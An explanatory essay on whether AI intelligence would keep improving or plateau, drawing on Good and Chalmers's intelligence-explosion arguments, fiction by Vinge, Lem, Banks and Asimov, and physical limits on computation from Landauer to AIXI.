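# Does Intelligence Stop Improving? The Evidence from Fiction, Theory, Biology, Research and Machines

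## What it would mean for intelligence to plateau

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which build still more capable ones, with each round speeding up the next. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued since about whether such a process would continue or level off.

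That last inference depends on a premise Good left unstated, that each improvement makes enough further improvement possible. Suppose instead that the first machine builds a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the next gain is 5%, the one after is 2.5%, and the gains keep halving. If the first machine scores 100, its successors score 110, 115.5 and about 118.4, and none ever passes 122, although every machine designs a better one. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), is the source of these percentages and calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

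The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains converges on a limit. Chalmers answers in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his version of the argument assumes each system is more intelligent than its maker by at least a fixed amount. That assumption meets the mathematical objection, but the dispute then becomes whether real systems would keep making gains of that size. Chalmers accepts that his case may largely depend on this.

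Chalmers also repeats a parody he heard from a teacher in a Berkeley audience. A "superteacher" is someone we have taught to be better at teaching than every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The argument has the same form as Good's, so that form alone cannot make Good's conclusion true. A teacher who is 10% better won't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain may limit the whole sequence. On machine design, Chalmers says the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. This one extreme case comes from within the human range, so it makes the thesis plausible near that range but gives little information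 about what happens far above it.

### Terms that need keeping apart

A ceiling is a level that an ability cannot pass, no matter how much more effort goes into improving it. A plateau, which need not be a ceiling, is a level at which a measured ability stops rising, or rises too little to matter, over the period being considered. Diminishing returns mean that each further unit of effort yields less improvement than the one before.

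Diminishing returns slow progress, but they do not by themselves set a ceiling. Suppose a system gains 10 points in its first round of improvement, 5 in the second, 3⅓ in the third, and 10/n in the nth. The total of such a series grows without bound, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. But the first 100 points take more than 12,000 rounds, or about a thousand years at one round a month, and anyone who watched for a single century would reasonably report a plateau. So it takes separate arguments to show that a limit exists, that it is close enough to matter, and that progress slows before reaching it.

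Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the next. Ord uses the term broadly, including for cases where people still do almost all the work or the gains soon fade. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces a stricter usage to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who required the improvement to increase the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at some task. Good's argument needs this stricter kind of improvement, since a program might get steadily better at chess without getting any better at making chess programs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the process need not involve one program rewriting its own code, since it can run through a whole research organisation of people, AI agents and computers. It also notes that a rising share of AI labour in such an organisation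 does not yet demonstrate sustained recursive improvement.

### Four things that people call a plateau

In the simplest case, the ability itself stops rising, and problems that were too hard to solve remain so even with more effort.

More often people mean that each further gain in ability takes more effort. The writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argued that only the inputs to AI were growing exponentially. When he asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil for evidence of exponential gains in intelligence, Kurzweil replied that each additional level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation and in the complexity of algorithms. Kelly read this as almost the opposite of an explosion. But ability would still rise at a steady pace as long as the inputs kept growing exponentially, and would slow when their growth slowed. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From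 AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, or ten billionfold over a decade. That decade would add ten equal steps of ability if each tenfold increase in compute adds one step, but would multiply ability ten billion times if ability grows in proportion to compute. They leave open whether ability will follow one of these patterns or something in between.

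Scores may also level off only because the test can't measure further improvement. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top systems are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level the test appears to allow. The systems may still be improving, but their scores can no longer show it. If the top systems cluster well below the test's apparent maximum, the paper calls this stagnation instead. Stagnation may come from a real limit of current systems, from noise or from faults in the test, and later systems may overcome it.

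Finally, ability may keep rising while its practical benefits do not. Kelly calls the contrary belief "thinkism". In his best example, he argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) take the prospect of an explosion very seriously, but they grant that success on benchmarks may not raise productivity in real work. Chalmers frames the problem usefully without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity, an assumption Kelly rejects. A capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, may grow explosively without a matching improvement in another capacity that people care about, such as solving scientific problems or making peace. How closely two capacities are linked has to be established empirically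 for each pair.

### Where a ceiling could lie

Ord distinguishes six points at which improvement might stop. The most general is the limit of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some things, would lose a game stacked heavily enough against it, and could not predict every chaotic system. A tighter limit is on intelligence per unit of resource. Even with the best possible hardware and algorithms, a mind confined to the solar system would have the energy of only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow.

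Two more ceilings come from particular ways of building minds. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits, and the best possible neural network (the type of program behind current AI) may use its computing power far less well than another kind of program could. Training data could impose a fifth ceiling. Much knowledge is hard to put into words or depends on context, so a very intelligent system might remain unskilled in some field because its data lacked the relevant information.

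Improvement may also stall earlier than any of these because of a limit in the system that began it. An AI agent, for example, runs inside a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold might gain something, but Ord thinks it is very unlikely to take off if the underlying model stays the same. Chalmers considers an even earlier failure, in which minds better than ours are possible but people are not clever enough to build the first one.

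Only the limits of intelligence itself, and of intelligence per unit of resource, are absolute ceilings. The others hold until someone changes the chip, the algorithm, the data or the starting point. Whether a self-improving system could make such changes is a main point of disagreement between those who expect it to stall and those who do not. Chalmers thinks it could, because a designer can spot a promising region of possible designs some way off and move straight there instead of improving by small steps. His argument relies on the vast number of possible paths, which is a reason for hope more than a proof. Ord notes that people who discuss intelligence explosions sometimes assume, without saying so, that one would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then reason about the result as if it were all-knowing or perfectly rational. If the process can stop at a lower ceiling,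 two explosions with different starting points could end at quite different levels.

### Why the choice of scale matters

Whether an ability is speeding up or slowing down depends partly on the units. Ord illustrates this with chess. A player's or program's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Suppose, ignoring draws, that a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points every year.

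| Year | Elo points gained | Odds of beating the opponent | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same program. Its Elo rating rises in a straight line, its odds of winning grow exponentially, by a factor of ten every four years, and its share of games won looks like a plateau.

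The philosopher David Thorstad's well-known argument against the intelligence explosion runs into this difficulty. He holds that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, he cites a finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential improvements in hardware bring only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Transistor counts in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. If the gains in chess and Go are measured in Elo, which is a logarithmic scale, then linear gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. The other fields use other measures, which need to be checked separately. Part of the argument still holds whatever the units, because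 if every tenfold improvement in the odds takes a fixed multiple of the hardware, reporting the result differently does not reduce the hardware needed.

Chalmers concedes that his own argument for an intelligence explosion has the same weakness. For any measure of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled version, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He therefore accepts only measures that fit our intuitive sense of more and less intelligent, so the argument depends a good deal on intuition.

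Some conclusions stay the same under any rescaling that keeps systems in the same order. These include which of two systems is better, whether an ability has completely stopped improving, and when a program first solved a given problem. Claims about time also stay the same. If AI research starts to deliver ten years' worth of progress in one year, it does so whether progress is measured in Elo, odds or any other unit. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of advances compressed into months or less, which is therefore a more robust definition than any based on the shape of a curve.

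Growth that is faster than exponential on one measure may not be on another, since a quantity can grow faster than any exponential while its logarithm does not. Ord shows that growth to infinity by a finite date is a safer property, because if a measure grows this way, so does its logarithm. Even this property does not carry over between a measure with an upper limit and one without. A machine's average time between failures goes to infinity on the day its reliability reaches 100%, although nothing about the machine itself has become infinite. Measures of AI research can differ in the same way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency as research output per unit of computing power on the tasks already automated. Capability must level off once it reaches 100%, whatever happens to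 the systems, but the definition of efficiency sets no upper limit.

### The positions, and what could decide between them

Those who expect a near plateau think the limit may lie at or just above human ability. Kelly asks what evidence there is that the limit "is not us", which is a fair question but not evidence for a near limit. Chalmers and others who defend a distant ceiling accept that physics and computation impose limits, but find it unlikely that evolution happened to stop close to them. A third group holds that no limit matters in practice, because any ceiling would still leave room for an intelligence explosion and all its consequences. Few if any in this group think that intelligence literally has no limit, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite.

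Physics and the theory of computation can prove that a ceiling exists and sometimes establish its height, though a ceiling far above human intelligence would settle little. Growth models can show which conditions make a loop of self-improvement accelerate or fade, but whether those conditions hold has to be measured. Human and animal minds offer real cases of levelling off, although machines may not share their bodily constraints. The history of research and computing records how returns diminish when people do most of the work. Experiments with self-improving programs test the loop directly, on a small scale and usually on narrow tasks. Measurements of current AI development concern the systems in dispute, but Ord warns that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, returns over a limited stretch can neither confirm an intelligence explosion nor rule one out. Novelists can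 describe a mind that stops improving for a stated reason, and although fiction contains no measurements, readers can ask whether that reason would hold for a real mind.

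## Minds that stop improving in fiction, and what fiction can show

Science fiction has many machines far cleverer than people, and in several of the best-known stories something keeps them from improving further. The cause matters more than the fact that they stop, because readers can compare it with the real world.

### A ceiling that depends on place

The American novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge did more than almost anyone to spread the idea of a technological singularity. In *Vernor Vinge*, he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that people will very likely create beings smarter than humans in every way, and that nobody can know beforehand what the world will be like after that.

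His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) takes place in a galaxy where the laws of physics differ from region to region and cap what any mind can do. In the Unthinking Depths, around the galactic core, even human-level thought fails. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where people can think but cannot travel faster than light or build a truly intelligent machine. Further out, the Beyond allows faster-than-light travel and much better automation. The outermost region is the Transcend, where superhuman minds called Powers arise.

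Location, rather than the mind itself, sets the limit on intelligence. A ship's computer becomes less intelligent as the ship moves towards the galactic core and recovers as the ship moves back out. The characters eventually fight off a hostile Power by making the Slow Zone surge outwards over a large part of the galaxy.

Vinge's prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), is more useful for thinking about plateaus. Its characters live inside the Slow Zone and have never heard of the Zones. In thousands of years, their civilisation has never managed to build an intelligent machine, and they count artificial intelligence among the "Failed Dreams" of an earlier age. That is a sensible conclusion from everything they have seen, but intelligent machines are possible elsewhere in the galaxy.

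### Barriers between one kind of mind and the next

In *Imaginary Magnitude*, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem places the obstacle to greater intelligence inside the growing mind itself. The 1985 English edition includes all of *Golem XIV*, the fictional lectures of a military supercomputer that refuses to plan wars and instead talks to scholars at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the lecture "About Itself", Golem asks the audience to imagine inflating a human brain like a balloon. Its IQ climbs to 200, 300 and 400, and then it enters a "zone of silence". The brain has grown too much to work as it did before but lacks the organisation to work as a stronger mind, so its existing abilities begin to fail. If something reorganises it, it emerges above the zone as a very different and stronger mind, with another zone somewhere above that.

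Evolution cannot cross such a zone, because an animal with a paralysed brain dies before its descendants can reach the other side. Golem crossed by dividing itself into a part to be rebuilt and a part to do the rebuilding. It also kept a rescue routine meant to revive it if the attempt failed. It realised only afterwards that the routine could not have worked, since the process is partly irreversible, and that it had had "more luck than sense". An earlier machine, Golem XIII, entered the same zone by another route, climbed higher at first and then got stuck. Its engineers did not understand what was happening and called it a schizophrenic defect.

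Two or three crossings don't guarantee another, either. Each zone has several ways through, and some produce a mind whose design rules out the next crossing. Golem compares such minds to insects, which keep evolving into new species but never into anything other than insects, because of their external skeletons.

Golem also argues that a clever mind can't work out the safe route beforehand. The argument borrows from Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that can't be proved within it. In Golem's version, a mind can describe itself only with the means of its current level. Designing the next level takes richer means, which a mind gets only by reaching that level. Golem compares this to a club whose entrance fee is always more than the applicant has.

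A mind between two zones can keep learning. Golem says humans may add to their knowledge without limit, "but only in a human way". So a civilisation could publish new science for a million years while the kind of mind doing the science never changed. Measuring its knowledge would show steady growth even though the power of the individual mind had reached a plateau.

In Lem's account, the energy a mind needs also rises exponentially with its level. A brain of the twelfth zone would need an ocean to cool it, and one of the eighteenth would turn the continents to lava. A mind that wanted to keep advancing would have to leave Earth, wrap itself around a star and eventually compress itself until it was close to becoming a black hole. In an earlier lecture Golem concedes that known physics sets a highest level, though it doesn't rule out that a sufficiently advanced mind could change the physics.

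Golem itself has stopped improving. It says it could go on but has decided to wait, mainly because choosing one route upwards means giving up all the others. Its more advanced "cousin", a machine called Honest Annie, has already gone one zone higher and hardly speaks to anyone. One night both machines briefly draw extra power, and Golem never speaks again. Richard Popp, the fictional MIT researcher who writes the afterword, cannot tell whether they ascended or destroyed themselves in the attempt.

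In a later commentary, Lem wrote that Golem's views were generally his own, magnified as if by a projector. He singled out Golem's views on the accidental origin of humans and the way organisms serve their genetic code, but advised readers not to take the story of Golem's parting from humanity entirely seriously. Owczarek (2019), in *Rozum wyzwolony. Golem XIV jako przykład osobliwości technologicznej*, treats Golem as an example of a technological singularity. She thinks Lem goes too far in having the body set the limits of the mind, because some human mental powers work only by means of a body.

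### Minds that stay, and minds that leave

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels (1987–2012), machines called Minds run the ships and habitats of a rich and peaceful galactic civilisation. Banks gives no physical reason for them to stop improving. In his essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), he explains that they do most of their thinking in hyperspace, where light travels faster, so they avoid the light-speed limit that real computers face. The Minds also design other Minds, which is all that Good's argument requires. Even so, the Culture remains recognisably the same society for thousands of years.

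Part of the reason is that the Minds have other things to do. They look after billions of people, gossip, scheme and, in *Excession* (1996), amuse themselves by imagining universes with different physical laws. The other part is that a Mind or a whole civilisation can "Sublime", leaving the material universe for a form of existence that nobody left behind understands. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a perfect artificial intelligence, built without its makers' cultural baggage, always Sublimes at once. The Minds that remain therefore have some attachment to staying. A visitor who surveyed them would find a stable level of ability but learn nothing about how capable the departed Minds had become.

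Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), stays near one level with no such explanation. He learns to paint, play the violin and tell jokes badly, but he doesn't try to redesign his own mind. The episode "The Measure of a Man" (1989) explains that there is only one of him because nobody can reproduce his dead creator's work, but it doesn't explain why he never upgrades himself. The same episode puts his speed at 60 trillion operations a second, which must have sounded enormous in 1989 but is less than a good gaming graphics card can do now.

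The series comes closest to the question in "The Offspring" (1990), in which Data builds a daughter, Lal. She soon uses contractions such as "I'm" and then begins to feel emotions, neither of which he can do. This is a small case of one machine building a better one, but Lal's brain fails and she dies by the end of the episode. Data never tries again on screen, and he stays much the same as the series continues.

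### A computer that grows until the universe ends

Isaac Asimov wrote the opposite story in "The Last Question" (1956). In 2061 two drunk technicians ask a giant computer, Multivac, whether anyone can reverse entropy, the gradual running down of the universe. Multivac replies that it has insufficient data. Over trillions of years people ask Multivac's successors the same question and always get the same reply. In one period each machine spends a million years or more gathering the data it needs to design a more capable successor, which absorbs its predecessor's memory. The story thus describes recursive self-improvement nine years before Good's paper.

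The stars go out and humanity merges with the last computer, which keeps working. When it has collected all the data and related them in every possible way, it finds the answer and restarts the universe.

Asimov sets no limit on how far the mind can improve, but for almost the entire life of the universe it lacks the data it needs to find the answer. If the story had ended a billion years earlier, it would have been about a machine that kept improving and still could not solve the one problem people cared about.

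### Characters who outthink their author

Vinge ran into the difficulty of writing such minds at the start of his career. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee with artificially increased intelligence. When he proposed a sequel about a human who receives the same treatment, the magazine editor John W. Campbell replied that Vinge couldn't write it and neither could anyone else. To work out everything a much cleverer character would do, an author would have to be just as clever.

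This was a serious nuisance for someone who liked stories about interstellar empires. Vinge told Blaschke that such empires now looked like events of a post-human era, and neither he nor his readers were post-human. One way out was a huge disaster that knocked civilisation back to a lower level. Another was the Zones, which he described as "a very tunable restriction on progress". He added that one can often spot how other people's hard science fiction keeps the background intelligible, either by setting the story before superhuman minds arrive or by holding them offstage. He was blunter in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (McCauley, 2009), where he said that the Zones were "just a fiction to make these stories possible".

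So the Zones were not Vinge's forecast. In the same interview he said that, apart from catastrophes such as nuclear war, a singularity was the most likely outcome for the near future. In *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (Ottinger, 2011), he said he would be surprised if it had not happened by 2030, barring such a catastrophe.

In his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge considered how the singularity might fail to happen for reasons unrelated to regional physics. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers assumed, he wrote, and the computers of the time could then be short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion. In that case, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement. The result would be very powerful machines that people could not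 improve further.

In his 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, Vinge put the blame mainly on software. In his scenario, nobody ever learns to write programs that make full use of the hardware, and large projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Customers then see little point in buying faster chips, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) falters although no physical barrier is in sight. Research on materials also stagnates, partly because it relied on each new generation of computers. He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams", a phrase that recalls his own novel.

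This is a much better argument about plateaus than the Zones are. It has a chain of causes, with symptoms that people could look for. It also shows how a ceiling on one input could produce a plateau in another: limits on programmers' skill could stop chips from getting faster, even though chips still had plenty of room to improve.

### Why counting stories proves nothing

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to treating fiction as evidence. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that when he brings up advanced AI, people often respond with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They know these stories are invented, but they reason as though they were a few historical cases. A forecaster can also spread probability over many possible futures, while a novelist has to pick one and fill it with detail, and each added detail makes that exact future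 less likely.

Authors write about machines that stop improving because they make good stories. If a machine improves without limit, the human characters soon have nothing left to do. A machine that is brilliant but stuck can be a friend, a rival or a problem that the hero solves. Campbell's reply to Vinge gives another reason, which is that authors can portray only minds they can more or less imagine.

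A little probability shows how much damage this does. Seeing many plateaus in fiction should change someone's odds on a real plateau by a factor equal to

P(many fictional plateaus, if real minds level off) ÷ P(many fictional plateaus, if they do not).

If writers invent stalled minds because those are the minds they can write, the two probabilities are about the same. If both are 80%, the factor is 1 and the odds don't change. An author may know some relevant science, which would move the factor a little away from 1, but then the evidence is the science, which a reader can check without the novel.

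The argument works just as well against stories of unlimited growth. Asimov can write a computer the size of a universe because it has a single line for most of the story. Lem makes Golem talk down to humans and complain throughout about the poverty of their language. Banks sends the most radical minds out of the universe. All three keep most of the superhuman thinking out of sight, whether or not the mind stops improving.

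### What survives if the stories are thought experiments

The best reply is that a story can be useful without being a sample of anything. *Votum separatum*, a page on Lem's official website, calls Golem's view of humanity primarily a thought experiment. The "superteacher" is also a short fiction, and it exposes the gap in Good's argument although no superteacher exists. A longer story can be useful in the same way if it describes a mechanism clearly enough for readers to ask whether it could work outside the book. Vinge and Lem do this much better than the stories about Data, which offer no mechanism to examine.

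The Zones have no literal counterpart in reality, and nothing suggests that a computer would become more intelligent elsewhere in the galaxy. Astronomers have compared the spectral lines of very distant gas clouds with lines measured in laboratories, and found that the strength of electromagnetism is the same in both places to within about one part in 100,000.

The idea of a ceiling set by a mind's surroundings does carry over to reality. Ord's ceilings for silicon chips, neural networks and training data are of this kind. The traders in *A Deepness in the Sky* take a long run of failures under one set of conditions for a law about all conditions, and real observers could make the same mistake. Vinge's ceiling is harsher than the real ones because his traders cannot alter the physics around them or even detect that it varies, whereas engineers replace chips every few years.

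Lem's zone of silence has a fairly good counterpart in biology. A species can get stuck with a body plan when every small change makes the animal worse off, even though a very different plan would be better. Similarly, a half-finished rewrite of a large program usually works less well than the old version. But Golem is in danger because it can't undo its changes, and ordinary software doesn't have that problem. A program can copy itself exactly, change the copy, test it and delete it if it fails, a thousand times over, without any risk to the original. The zone would still stop such a program if good redesigns were too rare to find or took too much time or computation to test, and experiments with self-improving programs can examine that directly.

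Chalmers hopes that a designer could jump straight to a distant but better kind of design. Lem brings out an assumption in this hope, which is that the designer could recognise such a design. Golem denies that any mind can recognise a design so far above its own. Neither side proves its view, but they disagree on a specific question, which is how well a mind can judge a design better than its own before building it.

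The Gödelian argument is weaker than Golem makes it sound. At most it shows that a mind can't be certain in advance that a crossing will succeed, but certainty isn't necessary. Evolution produced human brains without understanding anything, and engineers train neural networks whose workings they can only partly explain. Golem got through its own first zone without a theory. It even says that a mind can do the task without risk only after someone has done it "at full risk", which implies that the task can be done. The argument therefore suggests that improvement would be slower and more dangerous, but doesn't show that it must stop.

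Golem's decision to wait could also have a real counterpart. A system that could not check whether its goals would survive being rebuilt would have a reason to delay. But this is a weak general limit on intelligence, because it holds only if every system capable of going further makes the same choice, and in Lem's story Honest Annie does not.

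## Limits set by physics, computation and logic

A computer needs energy, takes up space and cannot send signals faster than light, so physics limits any mind that runs on one. Mathematics adds limits that would hold even on a computer with unlimited time and memory. How much these limits matter for a plateau depends on how far above present systems they lie, and for some of them a short calculation gives a fairly good estimate.

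### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.693. The MIT researcher Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), explains why erasing a bit produces heat. The basic laws of motion never turn two different states into the same state, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. It can go to another part of the memory, in which case the computer has only moved it, or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

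At 300 K, roughly room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A very large AI data centre supplied with one gigawatt, or 10^9 joules a second, could therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second.

Real chips fall far short of this limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) used the example of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, which performs about 10^15 floating-point operations a second on 700 watts. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, which here have 16 bits each. If none of the power went to cooling, a gigawatt would run 1.4 million H100s, which would perform about 1.4 × 10^21 operations a second in total. Dividing the limit for a gigawatt by this total suggests that chips could become 250 million times more efficient.

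That comparison is misleading, because one multiplication involves thousands of transistors switching on or off. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, which Ho and colleagues treat as typical, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10^19 switches a second, or 15,000 for every operation. Each switch uses about 5 × 10^-17 joules. If we count a switch as one erasure, that is about 17,000 times Landauer's minimum, which leaves a lot of room for improvement but far less than a factor of 250 million.

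The human brain runs on about 20 watts. A common middle estimate of its computing rate is 10^15 operations a second, but the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower. At 10^15, the brain is as fast as one H100 and about 35 times as energy-efficient. But under Landauer's principle, 20 watts could erase almost 7 × 10^21 bits a second at body temperature. So evolution also left the brain well short of this limit, unless each brain operation erases millions of bits.

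Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information. A step that can be reversed, such as turning every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0, has no minimum energy use, although John von Neumann had guessed in the 1950s that every logical step had one. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could carry out any computation using only reversible steps. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste less heat than ordinary ones, but a real machine would still use energy to erase its errors. So a very different kind of chip could use less energy than Landauer's principle allows for ordinary chips.

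### Speed, memory and distance

Reversible computing does not avoid the limit on speed. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann argued from quantum mechanics that matter of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, this is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second. Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle, but a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin gives a similar bound on firmer grounds. A system with average energy E can move from one distinguishable state to another at most 4E/h times a second. If all its energy went into computing, a kilogram of matter could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't help, because each then runs more slowly and the total number of operations a second stays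 the same.

Memory has a limit as well. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein showed that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h divided by 2π. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, that is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Only a black hole reaches the Bekenstein bound, and Lloyd estimates that a litre containing a kilogram's worth of energy as hot radiation could store about 2 × 10^31 bits.

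Lloyd's imaginary one-kilogram machine, which he calls the "ultimate laptop", would have a temperature of about 600 million degrees and look like a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in every ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun. Lloyd also describes a less extreme version, which stores one bit on each atomic nucleus of ordinary matter and performs about 10^40 operations a second.

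An H100 board weighs a kilogram or two, so these figures are roughly comparable with its 1.5 × 10^19 switches a second. The ordinary-matter computer would be about 10^21 times faster, and the ultimate laptop more than 10^31 times. If speed doubled every two years, as in the heyday of Moore's law, computers would need about 140 years to reach the lower speed and just over 200 for the higher one. Nobody knows how to build either machine, so both speeds are upper limits and not forecasts.

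The speed of light restricts how large a mind can be and still act as one. A signal takes at least 2R/c to cross a computer of radius R. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100, and would take about 42 milliseconds, or nearly 80 million such cycles, to cross a computer the size of the Earth. A machine of that size could do an enormous amount of computation, but its parts would have to do most of it separately. But signals in brains are far slower. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at only about 100 metres a second, and in the time one takes to travel the 15 centimetres or so from one end of a brain to the other, light could travel 450 kilometres.

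### How much room present chips and software have left

Lloyd's limits are too far away to be much use in predicting the next few decades. Ho and colleagues estimated the limit for CMOS, the type of silicon circuit in nearly all present processors. They started with the energy a transistor needs to switch reliably, which is 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum because with less energy, random heat would flip bits. They then added the energy needed to charge the wires between transistors, which in modern chips often exceeds the switching energy. The capacitance of a centimetre of this wiring, which determines how much energy it takes to charge, barely changed between 2007 and 2022.

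Several of these quantities are uncertain, so they gave each one a range and ran a simulation that repeatedly drew values from those ranges. Their central estimate for the best possible CMOS chip was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. For 16-bit operations, which they expect to use 16 times as much energy, the estimate is about 2.9 × 10^14 per joule, or roughly 200 times the efficiency of the H100. The range within one standard deviation runs from about 40 to about 1,000 times. Efficiency had been doubling every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years from 2023.

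This is the best physical evidence for a plateau that people alive now might see, but the plateau is only in the energy efficiency of CMOS chips. The estimate leaves out reversible, analogue and optical computing. Even a CMOS chip at the central estimate would perform about six times as many operations per joule as the brain, if we use the middle figure for the brain.

The limit also restricts how far the cost of computing can fall. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years took about $3,000 of electricity. If chips became free and reached the central estimate, the same computing would still need about $15 of electricity. The total cost would have fallen about 2,000-fold, and it could not fall further unless electricity became cheaper or the technology changed.

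Software must have a ceiling too. A computer with a fixed amount of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them is the best. But there are far too many to search through, and nobody knows how good the best one is. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) treats software as a separate source of progress, which includes training methods, improvements to a model after its main training, and better ways to use computing power while the model runs. The paper is presented as a rough research note, with less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions.

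Human learning gives a rough minimum for how much AI software could still improve, because it shows that a better way to learn exists. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years. The largest AI training runs have used more than 10^26, so a program that learned as efficiently as a person would need less than a hundredth of the computing. But the brain's rate is an estimate, and if the true rate is a hundred times higher, the gap disappears. The gap in data is harder to dismiss. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, while large language models train on more than 10 trillion, though evolution may have given the child a head start that the word count leaves out.

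Genewein and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of AI training has recently grown by a factor of three to six each year. At the slower rate, a hundredfold gain would take a little over four years. So the human brain shows that a better method is possible, but it is a poor guide to where software would stop improving.

### The best possible agent

Around 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an imaginary agent that learns and acts as well as any agent could. AIXI receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, without knowing beforehand what kind of world it is in.

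AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives each one a weight of 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. This is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. After each observation, AIXI uses the ordinary rules of probability to raise the weights of the environments that predicted it and lower the others. It then calculates the average reward to expect from every possible plan across the weighted environments, and takes the first step of the best plan. AIXI tries an unfamiliar action when the information it would gain is likely to bring more reward later, so it needs no separate instruction to explore.

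In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence. An agent π scores

Υ(π) = Σ 2^-K(μ) × V(π, μ)

where μ is an environment, V is the total reward that the agent can expect in it, and the sum runs over all computable environments. An agent therefore scores well if it does well in a very wide range of situations, with the simpler ones counting for more. AIXI chooses its actions to make exactly this sum as large as possible, so no agent can score higher. It need not win everywhere, and a program built for chess could easily beat it in its first few games.

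Nobody can build AIXI, because working out its weights would require determining which of infinitely many programs will go on producing output and which will get stuck, and no program can determine that in general. People can build approximations that test programs up to a certain length for a certain time. These improve with more computing power, but very slowly if they work by brute force, because every extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to test.

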